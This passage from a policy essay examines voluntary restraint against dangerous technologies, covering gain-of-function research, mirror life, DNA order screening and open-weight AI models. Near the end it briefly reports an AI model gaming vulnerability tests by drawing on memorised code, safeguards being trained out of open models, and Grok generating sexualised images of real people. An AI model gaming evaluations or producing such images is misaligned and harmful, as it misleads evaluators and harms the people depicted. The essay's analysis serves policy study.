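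In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and other pathogens in federal laboratories, the American government paused its own funding for some gain-of-function research on influenza and two coronaviruses. Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals. By 2019 it had approved further work by both Fouchier's and Kawaoka's teams.

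A broader policy followed in 2024 and took effect in May 2025, the same month President Trump ordered a replacement. Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025) reports that his order suspended funding until a new policy was ready and gave officials 120 days to act on it. They missed the deadline, and a former NIH contractor who had reviewed drafts told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

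The United States Government (2026) finally released the policy in July. It bans federal funding for research that could have serious consequences for society and would, for example, make a pathogen more harmful, help it spread or recreate an extinct one. An independent body must review proposals that might fall under the ban. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their current funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

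Wain-Hobson welcomes the policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* and says it rules out experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Others find it too vague. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime supporter of tighter rules, who thinks the policy could turn out either too lax or too strict. The article adds that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology says the policy would make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

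The main gap in federal oversight is privately funded research. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that oversight generally does not cover this research unless it involves a list of especially dangerous agents. The new policy narrows the gap by requiring institutions that receive federal life-science money to report such research even when somebody else pays for it. Under the 2024 policy, according to COGR, an association of research institutions, NIH only encouraged these institutions to oversee it. An institution that takes no federal money can still ignore the new policy, but doing so may count against it if it later applies for funding. The government says that stopping all such research in the United States would require a new law.

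Fourteen years after a few dozen scientists agreed to pause, the rules are much stricter, but they still depend on who is paying.

### Horsepox, 2018

In January 2018 a team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta published a paper on how it had made horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is not known to be a serious danger to people and may be extinct in nature, but it is related to the smallpox virus, which killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it. Tonix, an American drug company, paid for the work because it hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine.

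No moratorium applied to the team's work on horsepox. International rules restrict work with smallpox DNA but do not cover horsepox, and the team acted lawfully. Few laboratories had comparable experience with poxviruses, but the project went ahead because one of them judged it worthwhile.

Evans argued that the work ended a pointless debate. In his view, a synthetic poxvirus was bound to follow because scientists had already made poliovirus and the 1918 flu virus, and governments needed to know that destroying the last smallpox stocks would not permanently remove the danger. He had told a World Health Organization committee about the result in 2016, over a year before publishing it. A *PLOS ONE* committee reviewed the paper for possible misuse and concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks.

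Critics, including the biosecurity specialists Gregory Koblentz and Tom Inglesby, replied that the work made it easier to recreate smallpox. They doubted that the world needed another vaccine, since safer ones already existed. They also argued that knowing something can be done helps an attacker, and that a published account saves him some trial and error.

Both sides were probably partly right. The work did give governments a clearer warning, and the team's long experience meant that a novice could not simply repeat it. But even if someone else would soon have done it, a few years' delay might have given governments time to tighten controls on the necessary materials. The committee also reviewed the experiment only after it was done. A journal can refuse a paper, but by then the authors know the result and may already have told others.

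The 2026 American policy would deny federal money to a project that recreated an extinct agent and could cause serious harm. That ban would not cover a Canadian project paid for by a drug company.

### Heritable genome editing, 2015–25

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that any resulting child can pass the change on. CRISPR, a gene-editing tool developed in 2012, made this much easier. In December 2015 an international summit in Washington, organised by the American, British and Chinese academies, stated that it would be irresponsible to use the technique to create a pregnancy until it was safe and had broad public support.

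Hundreds of laboratories could probably edit an embryo by then, and many fertility clinics could transfer one. The statement carried no penalties. The American academies said in a 2017 report that clinical trials might one day be acceptable under strict conditions, and some readers took this as permission.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists almost unanimously condemned him. There were other ways to protect the girls from HIV, and the edits did not match the natural mutation he was trying to copy. He and his team had also misled participants and forged an ethics approval, according to Chinese investigators.

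Several scientists abroad had known of his plans. Some urged him to stop, but none raised the alarm publicly. They may have felt bound by confidentiality, and they had no obvious body to report him to. A voluntary norm is much weaker if people who learn of a coming breach have nowhere to report it.

In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. China's 2003 rules had prohibited what he did but carried no criminal penalty, so prosecutors relied on a law about unlicensed doctors. In 2021 China made implanting an edited embryo a crime if the circumstances are serious. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos for couples with inherited deafness. Russia's health ministry called this premature, and he did not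 go ahead.

In May 2025 three organisations representing researchers and companies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium. Within months, investors were funding companies that wanted to edit embryos:

- Preventive, in San Francisco, announced that it had raised about $30 million. It said it would first study whether the technique could be made safe. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had looked at countries where it might be allowed to work with embryos, including the United Arab Emirates.
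- Manhattan Genomics, in New York, said it wanted to correct mutations that cause disease.
- Bootstrap Bio considered doing its first trials in Honduras.

None of the companies planning to edit embryos had announced a pregnancy when their plans became public. Since late 2015 the US Congress has prevented the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that involve edited embryos. This blocks such trials in the United States but does not stop a company from doing private research there or moving a trial abroad. The three organisations that called for a moratorium could influence their own members, but a new company with its own investors does not need their approval.

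Breaking this norm is serious for the child, who may pass on harmful changes, but it does not endanger the whole population. China and other countries therefore had a chance to tighten the rules after He's announcement.

### Mirror life, since 2024

Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images of each other. Living things build proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms.

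In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against ever trying to make mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria, and published a supporting 299-page technical report. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to stop a mirror bacterium. The viruses that attack ordinary bacteria might not infect it, and most antibiotics would probably work poorly. It could then infect people, animals and plants and spread through the environment. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* points out that much of this is extrapolation, and that no one could confirm some of it without making the organism.

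Several of the scientists had hoped to create mirror life themselves, according to the release from the JCVI, a genomics institute. The scientists recommended that nobody permit or fund research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, but that work on mirror molecules continue, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). These molecules break down slowly in the body, which makes them useful as drugs.

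The response by October 2026 was broad but mostly voluntary:

- In Think Global Health, some of the scientists behind the warning say that, as far as they know, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria has stopped. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement in February 2025, after a meeting at Asilomar, that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that the risks are not severe.
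- Several American funders have said they won't support its creation, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Britain's main public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.
- UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a precautionary global moratorium. In March 2026 scientific advisers to the UN Secretary-General called the risks extraordinarily high and recommended a global forum to develop rules.
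- The July 2026 American policy treats the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal money cannot pay for it.

No binding global ban exists, and most of the funding rules do not reach private money.

Agreement is also less complete than the list suggests. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes a 2025 survey in which 27% of the professionals questioned wanted to prohibit research aimed at creating mirror organisms, 31% opposed a prohibition and 42% were unsure. But 80% thought governments should already be considering the issue. Ting Zhu, a Chinese molecular biologist who makes mirror molecules, says in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that mirror organisms are far beyond present-day science. He and others think a broad moratorium on early-stage research would be premature. Much of the disagreement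 is about where to stop, since the same techniques lead to both useful drugs and a mirror cell.

Wain-Hobson reports that even Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, whom he describes as fierce supporters of gain-of-function experiments, concluded in 2026 that nobody should make the organism itself.

### Acting before anyone can

Mirror life may be the most favorable case for voluntary restraint because researchers would give up little by holding back. The essay *Biological risk from the mirror world* describes the field as small and not heavily funded, so few careers or investments depend on it. Mirror molecules could serve nearly all the practical uses of a mirror organism, and the organism would also endanger its creator. Physicists in 1939 had a much harder choice because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first.

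The promise is also a weak test of restraint, because scientists give up little by making it now. Nobody knows how many would keep it if they were a year away from success. The UN advisers warned, in a passage that BBC Science Focus quotes, that progress could make the work cheaper and simpler and so increase "the range of actors" who might attempt it. The scientists who issued the 2024 warning thought the ability to create mirror life was at least ten years away, but AI may shorten that.

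Suppose that 50 laboratories could make a mirror bacterium, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so in any year. By the at-least-one formula, the chance that at least one of them does it is about 5% a year and 63% over 20 years. The pause at Asilomar had to last seven months, but the pause on making mirror bacteria has to last until scientists show that mirror life is safe or develop good defences against it, which may never happen.

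A malicious person can also learn from the warning what to aim for, a problem Szilard faced too. Its authors evidently judged that risk worth taking, since scientists were already working towards mirror cells without seeing the danger. Their judgment seems right while the work is still too difficult for any small group. The time gained is most useful if governments use it to pass laws that cover private research and to get suppliers to watch for suspicious orders.

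### What gave the norms force

| Case | Number able to act at the time | What happened to the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Probably a few dozen laboratories | The pause held for seven months and became a condition of grants |
| Bird flu | A few dozen groups | The pause held for a year, and American funding rules later replaced it |
| Horsepox | A limited number of poxvirus laboratories | No norm covered the work, and one team did it |
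| Heritable genome editing | Probably hundreds of laboratories, working with clinics | One team is known to have broken the norm, and companies now challenge it |
| Mirror life | None yet | No breach is known |

The numbers are rough, but they fit the earlier models, in which restraint gets harder to maintain as more actors become able to break it. The cases also differ in how much an actor would gain by breaking it. He Jiankui expected fame, and the companies hope to sell a service, but a mirror bacterium would have little commercial value.

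Funders had the most influence because they could act before an experiment took place. A scientist who needs an NIH grant has a strong reason to follow NIH's rules even if he disagrees with them. Some funders are trying to extend this influence by signing NTI's *Bio Funders Compact* (2024), a voluntary promise to review the safety and security of projects before paying for them and to check on researchers afterwards. But a scientist refused by one of these funders can look for one that hasn't signed, which makes the compact another weakest-link good.

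Journals have less power because they usually see the work only after it is finished. They can still reduce the reward for breaking a norm by refusing to publish the results. He Jiankui's paper on the gene-edited twins never appeared in a scientific journal.

The horsepox synthesis and the edited twins, the two clearest examples of work going ahead despite objections, did not depend on the funders whose rules had enforced earlier norms. Tonix paid for the horsepox project, and He Jiankui used at least some of his own money. Jurisdiction also mattered. Cline went abroad to treat patients, and embryo-editing companies have considered doing the same. National law still had some effect, since China punished He Jiankui and then strengthened its rules.

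The norm against editing embryos may have prevented other cases even though He Jiankui violated it. Suppose that ten teams would have produced edited children by 2018 without the norm, and that one did with it. The norm would have prevented 90% of the cases, but the public would have heard only about the one that happened. Nobody knows how many cases it actually prevented, and the number could be zero if everyone else held back for technical or legal reasons. Preventing nine cases out of ten would be a considerable success for embryo editing, but a single release of a pandemic virus might do nearly as much harm as ten.

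## Screening of DNA orders: a voluntary rule among suppliers

A scientist with private money can ignore a public funder, but anyone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence will usually need DNA made to order. Laboratories buy it online and receive it by post. By refusing orders, suppliers can therefore stop people who have made no pledge themselves, which the pledges by physicists and biologists mostly could not do.

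### What suppliers check

Suppliers screen an order by comparing its sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and by checking who the customer is. Gammack writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that when a sequence raises concern, his DNA company looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Many alarms are false, because harmless microbes share ordinary genes with dangerous ones, and vaccine researchers often have good reasons to order a pathogen's DNA.

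Screening works best against malicious outsiders. It does much less to prevent well-intentioned mistakes, since a respected laboratory with a legal but unwise project will normally pass. For example, a commercial supplier made the DNA for the horsepox project. Screening also wouldn't stop someone who already has access to a dangerous microbe at work.

### The consortium and the contest of 2009

In 2006 a reporter from *The Guardian* ordered a piece of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London flat, as EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) recounts. Many suppliers in the United States and Europe had begun to screen orders by then. But each had its own method, and a few refused to screen at all, according to *Double-Edged DNA* in Issues in Science and Technology.

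Two screening standards competed in 2009. The stricter one came from the Industry Association Synthetic Biology, a group of mostly small German companies, and required a human expert to examine any order that resembled a pathogen's genes. Two larger suppliers, DNA2.0 and GENEART, proposed a cheaper standard in which software would compare orders with a fixed list of dangerous sequences, with little expert review. Critics objected that a fixed list would miss dangers nobody had thought to include.

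Suppliers settled on the stricter standard. The German group adopted its code in early November 2009. About two weeks later, DNA2.0 and GENEART joined three other large suppliers in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose protocol kept the human experts. The five founders together claimed 80% of the market, according to European Biotechnology Science and Industry News' *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (2009). The American government published its own draft guidance eight days after the consortium's announcement, so the companies did not simply copy an official rule. But they had been consulting the FBI and other agencies for over three years, according to IGSC's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*.

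Stephen Maurer, a legal scholar at Berkeley who followed the contest closely, drew an optimistic lesson from it. In *How to Control Dual-Use Technologies in the Age of Global Commerce* (2010), Maurer and Fischer argue that voluntary industry standards could help control many dangerous technologies as treaties and government controls become less effective. Maurer argues that a strict standard can win mainly because of pressure from large customers.

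The consortium's protocol has five parts: screening sequences, screening customers, keeping records, refusing and reporting suspicious orders, and obeying the relevant laws. In 2017 members also agreed not to make any sequence whose closest match is the smallpox virus. The current version of the protocol dates from 2024.

The consortium had grown to 23 members by 2022, and AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) attributes most of the world's capacity for making genes to it. Before joining, applicants must show that they can screen orders. But EBRC found that the consortium didn't require members to prove it again later, a weakness much like that of the self-assessments in Responsible Care.

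### Why large buyers might insist on safety

*Industry Self-Governance and National Security* (Engelhardt and Maurer, 2012) models an industry in which suppliers sell a dual-use product to companies that develop medicines and other goods from it. After a disaster, the suppliers may have to pay for the damage, and the government may overreact with rules so strict that nobody can profitably use the product. Engelhardt and Maurer call this overreaction regulatory backlash.

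Engelhardt and Maurer find that fear of backlash is never an adequate substitute for full liability in keeping suppliers careful, and that it even makes matters worse.

A supplier may forgo screening that is worth its cost to the public, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose a disaster would cost the public $10 billion, and stricter screening would lower its yearly chance from 0.2% to 0.1% at a cost of $4 million a year. The screening would prevent an average of $10 million in public damage a year, so a supplier liable for all the damage would pay for it. If nobody can sue the supplier, but backlash would cost it $1 billion in future profits, the screening saves it an average of only $1 million a year, and it would not pay for it. If the disaster then happens, the public suffers the damage and also loses the medicines that the resulting rules keep from being developed.

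Large buyers can partly make up for this. Suppose backlash would cost the drug companies that buy the DNA $6 billion in total. If one company did all the buying, stricter screening would save it $6 million a year, so it would gain by insisting on the screening and covering the $4 million cost. If 20 equal companies shared the business, each would save only $300,000 and would prefer that another company paid, which is Olson's problem of large groups again. In the model, the industry's own rules approach the best possible rules when the buyers have strong market power.

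Suppliers may also have a self-interested reason to want a high screening standard. Engelhardt and Maurer show that established firms may be able to use one to keep new competitors out. That could make the public safer but DNA more expensive.

The model fits the outcome of 2009, and *Industry Self-Governance and National Security* describes some of the private rules as stronger than official American policy. But one contest is weak evidence, and public criticism of the cheaper standard may have mattered as much as the customers did. The model's conditions are also hard to meet. A small DNA company could never pay for the damage from an epidemic, whatever the courts decided. Many buyers are university laboratories, which individually have little power over suppliers and have good reason to look for a low price.

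### Where dangerous orders can get through

The suppliers outside the consortium are the most obvious gap, since a malicious buyer needs only one supplier to say yes.

How much the gap matters depends on what the buyer knows and what happens after a supplier refuses an order. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set out 2030 goals for Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want buyers to remain unsure which suppliers might let an order through.

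Suppose 80% of suppliers screen and 90% of those would catch a given dangerous order. A supplier picked at random then has a 72% chance of refusing it. If refusals have no consequences, a buyer who tries five suppliers has an 81% chance that at least one accepts. If the first refusal brings in the police, the chance falls to 28%. And if the buyer knows which suppliers never screen, the chance is close to 100%. Reporting suspicious orders is therefore about as important as refusing them.

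Sharing information among suppliers would also help. A supplier normally sees only its own orders, so a customer who splits a purchase among several companies may not alarm any of them. But the companies have commercial reasons to keep their customers' orders confidential, which makes a voluntary agreement to share them hard to reach.

Later tests have confirmed that screening has gaps. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled test orders that they should have stopped. In October 2025, a study in *Science* described a flaw in the screening software, which its makers corrected before the study appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The quick correction is encouraging, though each supplier still has to install it. The 2024 result is more worrying, because so many suppliers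 failed that membership of the consortium can't have made much difference.

Some customers may eventually stop needing suppliers, because machines called benchtop synthesizers can make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* reports that central companies still do nearly all synthesis, and that competition from them may limit the machines' spread. If the machines do spread, their makers will have to build screening into them, since no outside company will see what the customer prints.

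### Cost and competition

Gammack writes that screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means giving up a sale. A supplier that skips it may get the customer instead. He calls the current arrangement largely an honour system and wants Congress to replace it with enforceable rules.

Falling DNA prices increase the competitive pressure on suppliers that screen. If checking an order costs $5, that is 1% of a $500 order but 10% of a $50 one. Free screening software has made the automatic checks cheaper, but a person still has to investigate the orders it flags, and the temptation to skip that work matters more here than the cost of better software.

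Companies rarely ask for regulation, and when they do, it could be a sign that established firms want to burden smaller rivals. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists regulatory capture, in which firms control the rules meant to restrain them, among the main challenges for screening policy. But Gammack's complaint also fits the simple model of competition, and a law would give careful companies an assurance they can't get from a voluntary protocol.

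### From advice to conditions on funding

The first final American guidance, from 2010, was voluntary. It did remind suppliers of existing laws on exports and on a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, as IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* explains. The government revised the guidance in 2023.

In April 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Scientists with federal grants for life-science research would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from suppliers that followed the framework. The rule was due to start on 26 April 2025, and suppliers could declare their own compliance.

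Nine days after that date, in May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The same order suspended funding for gain-of-function research and called for proposals to Congress within 180 days. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) welcomed the call for proposals because the funding rules did not reach private laboratories. The 90 days passed without a replacement. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes the path forward after the order as uncertain.

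The confusion continued into the autumn of 2026. The standard for suppliers was due to expand on 13 October to cover sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on an official list. Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued its promised guidance.

The replacement finally came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its main terms:

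- Anyone who receives federal life-science money must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers.
- Those suppliers must check their customers, keep records for at least eight years, and send all but the shortest orders through a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.
- Screeners must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.
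- A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding at once and become ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. NIST staff will also test the screeners and suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. This is a large improvement on letting suppliers vouch for themselves, and it addresses the consortium's lack of retesting.

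In terms of Engelhardt and Maurer's model, the government has made itself the strong buyer. Thousands of laboratories that could not individually influence a supplier must now demand the same standard, and a supplier that refuses to meet it loses them all as customers.

Three American experts quoted in 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, broadly support the policy but see gaps in it. Kevin Esvelt notes that it covers only researchers with federal funding, though he hopes suppliers will end up screening everyone. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the machines already in laboratories, which the policy encourages manufacturers to buy back but doesn't require them to, and notes that some ways of altering DNA don't need synthesis. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that NIST will get enough money for all its new work.

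Making the policy workable may also help attackers guess which suppliers don't screen orders. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the government will publish a list of approved suppliers. Scientists need such a list to follow the rules, but attackers could use it to work out which suppliers aren't approved. Some of those suppliers may still screen their orders, so attackers couldn't be sure which ones don't.

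### Laws that would cover everyone

Only Congress can require American suppliers to screen orders from customers who take no federal money. In January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill, S. 3741, that would direct the Commerce Department to make suppliers screen every order and customer, as Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* explains. The House of Representatives has a similar bill, H.R. 10197. Researchers, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter in June.

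Neither bill had become law by mid-November. If Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, they will lapse and supporters will have to introduce them again. NTI is already aiming for the next Congress. California has considered its own bill, but Gammack expects a patchwork of state laws to be hard to administer and easy to avoid.

Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would impose legal duties on companies selling synthetic DNA of concern, if the European Parliament and the member states approve it. Hopkins also mentions an initiative in New Zealand.

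### Would dangerous buyers go elsewhere?

AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that under a national law, suppliers unwilling to screen would lose access to the American market, the largest in the world. This is its reply to the usual objection that customers will move to suppliers in countries without such a law. Hopkins similarly thinks American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign companies want American customers.

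This reply works well for large exporters, but less well for a small company that sells only within its own region and has no American customers to lose. A malicious buyer could look for exactly that kind of supplier, and an epidemic that began there would spread beyond the region. Displacing buyers to such suppliers can still help, because finding a supplier, trusting it and getting the DNA delivered each take time and may attract attention.

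International agreement would close more of the gap left by voluntary screening. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2026) argues that screening fits the treaty's obligations, because it controls access to dangerous DNA without hampering peaceful uses, and recommends that countries harmonise their controls. Progress may be slow. Van der Kley (2026) writes in *Voluntary Weapons Control* that governments have had limited interest in regulating the technologies that could produce biological weapons, because these weapons have traditionally been ineffective on the battlefield.

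Mandatory screening seems to cost little compared with the benefit that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected from screening and safeguards on AI models together. But the experts assumed that screening would be mandatory and would work. The American policy of November 2026 is mandatory for some buyers, and nobody has yet tested how well it works.

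## Software that some developers withheld and others released

A DNA supplier that turns a customer away withholds a physical product that is hard to make, but software is much easier to reproduce. If one developer withholds a program, another may write something similar, and once anyone publishes a working version, others can copy it with almost no effort.

### Face search

Google and Facebook could identify strangers from photographs years before the public could. In 2011 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said this was the only technology Google had developed and then judged too dangerous to release, according to Fast Company Middle East. Facebook's motives were less clear. It was already working on face recognition in 2010, but the reporter Kashmir Hill writes in a book quoted by SiliconANGLE (2023) that Facebook could wait "until some other company broke through". Facebook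 switched its system off in 2021 but kept the code.

Clearview AI, a small New York start-up, copied photographs from Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and other sites without asking anyone, and sold police a tool that searches them for a face. Hill exposed the company in January 2020, when its database held 3 billion faces. She later told EFF, a digital-rights group, that the database had grown to 30 billion. In an interview with Tate (2023), she says she first assumed a mastermind was involved, but the people she found were not exceptional engineers.

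Police were using Clearview by 2019, about eight years after Schmidt's remark. Google and Facebook's restraint explains only part of the delay, because face recognition also became much better and cheaper in those years. Both companies withheld the tool but left the photographs it needed easy to collect. Facebook, Google and others did not demand that Clearview stop until the public had found out about it (Hill, 2021, *Clearview AI scraped the internet to build a facial-recognition tool*).

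The recorded harm includes wrongful arrests. WHYY's *Face Recognition and What it Means for Our Privacy* describes how police handcuffed a man in front of his two young daughters because he looked like a shoplifter. Those police used other software, but in 2022 Randal Reid spent nearly a week in jail in Georgia after police in Louisiana relied on a false match from Clearview. Some people defend other uses, such as identifying Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine so that their families can bury them (Harvard Gazette, 2023).

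Clearview claimed to sell only to law enforcement, but a leaked client list included many businesses, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Clearview AI*. A 2022 legal settlement barred it from selling most private American companies access to its database. By then anyone could buy a similar search from another company, PimEyes.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. OpenAI feared that people would use the program for spam, fake news and impersonation, so it released only a small version at first. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

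In August OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and that nobody had yet published a full-size model. Days later two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published one. They estimated that training it would cost about $50,000. They argued that others could easily do the same, and that people needed such models to learn how to detect machine-written text.

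OpenAI's restraint therefore kept a model like GPT-2 from the public for about six months. Most of the groups able to end the delay chose not to, but one pair who meant well and judged the risk differently ended it, as in the unilateralist's curse. In November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Perhaps the delay gave people time to prepare, but it seems more likely that GPT-2 was too weak to do much damage.

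### Sexual deepfakes

In June 2019 an anonymous programmer released DeepNude, an app that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. He withdrew it within days of the first news coverage, saying that too many people would misuse it. Users had already downloaded the app, so withdrawing it barely delayed the spread of modified copies. In 2020 the security company Sensity found that people had used a service on the messaging app Telegram, apparently based on the same software, to make fake nudes of more than 100,000 women.

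Large companies' image generators have usually refused such requests. But around the start of 2026, users of the social network X found that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would undress women in photographs other people had posted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI restricted the feature in January, after several governments had objected. Unlike the copies of DeepNude, Grok runs on servers that its developer controls, so xAI could restrict the feature for every user at once.

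The United States had already passed the Take It Down Act in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including those made with AI, without consent. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. An EU ban on AI systems that make these images, or child sexual abuse material, applies from 2 December 2026. These laws give governments power over platforms and companies that sell such tools, but they will be much harder to enforce against someone who runs a copy of the software at home.

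### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

An AI company can run a model on its own servers, as with Grok, or publish the model's trained parameters, known as weights, for anyone to download. If it keeps the weights private, it can watch for misuse, ban customers, fix weak safeguards and withdraw the model. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that publishing the weights gives up these options permanently, because people can copy the model and run it where the developer can't monitor it.

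Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users with the weights can often undo this training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that further training can remove a model's internal safeguards, although external controls, such as those of a company that rents out computers, may survive.

A developer's usage rules are also harder to enforce once people can download its model. The developer can cut off a customer who breaks the rules on its own service, but to enforce them against someone using a downloaded copy, it would have to find that person and go to court. Some licence conditions don't cover private use at all. The licence for Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, requires certain businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement. TechInformed reports that this condition does not apply to internal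 use.

The size of the largest models is a partial obstacle. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which need 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each. That is far more than a home computer has, so most users would have to rent servers from a company that could refuse them. But this protection is temporary. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year.

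### How far behind open models are

Researchers measure the lag by taking an open model's test score and finding when a closed model first reached it. AISI and Epoch AI have published estimates, and other recent ones appear in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also published by Epoch AI, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

| Published | Source | Ability tested | Lag of leading open models |
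|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | About 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyberattacks | 4–7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cyberattacks | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General | About 3 months |

Open models appear to lag further behind closed ones in cyberattacks than in general ability. AISI tested two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, but on long simulated attacks it matched only one released nearly seven months earlier. The gap had still narrowed from the 6–10 months that AISI measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

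Raschka puts the lag at 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model on 3 December. It was 64 days when the model's weights came out on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so the lag at release better indicates how long a capability stays closed.

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimates that Chinese models' lag behind Western ones could grow to nine months, because Chinese developers are losing access to advanced chips and Western companies are making it harder to train new models on the outputs of theirs.

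On a particular dangerous task, an open model can also trail closed models by less than the average lag. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, built complete working attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that had appeared less than five months earlier, managed 56. Anthropic ran this comparison and has an interest in the result because it competes with Z.ai.

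In outside tests, the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). But in a separate test, which involved finding flaws planted in open-source code, the model drew on memorised code in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Tests of this kind may therefore overstate how well a model finds flaws in unfamiliar software.

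Kimi K3 was also released while the leading closed models were still ahead. In a joint British and American study, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be a harder target.

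### How much time restraint buys

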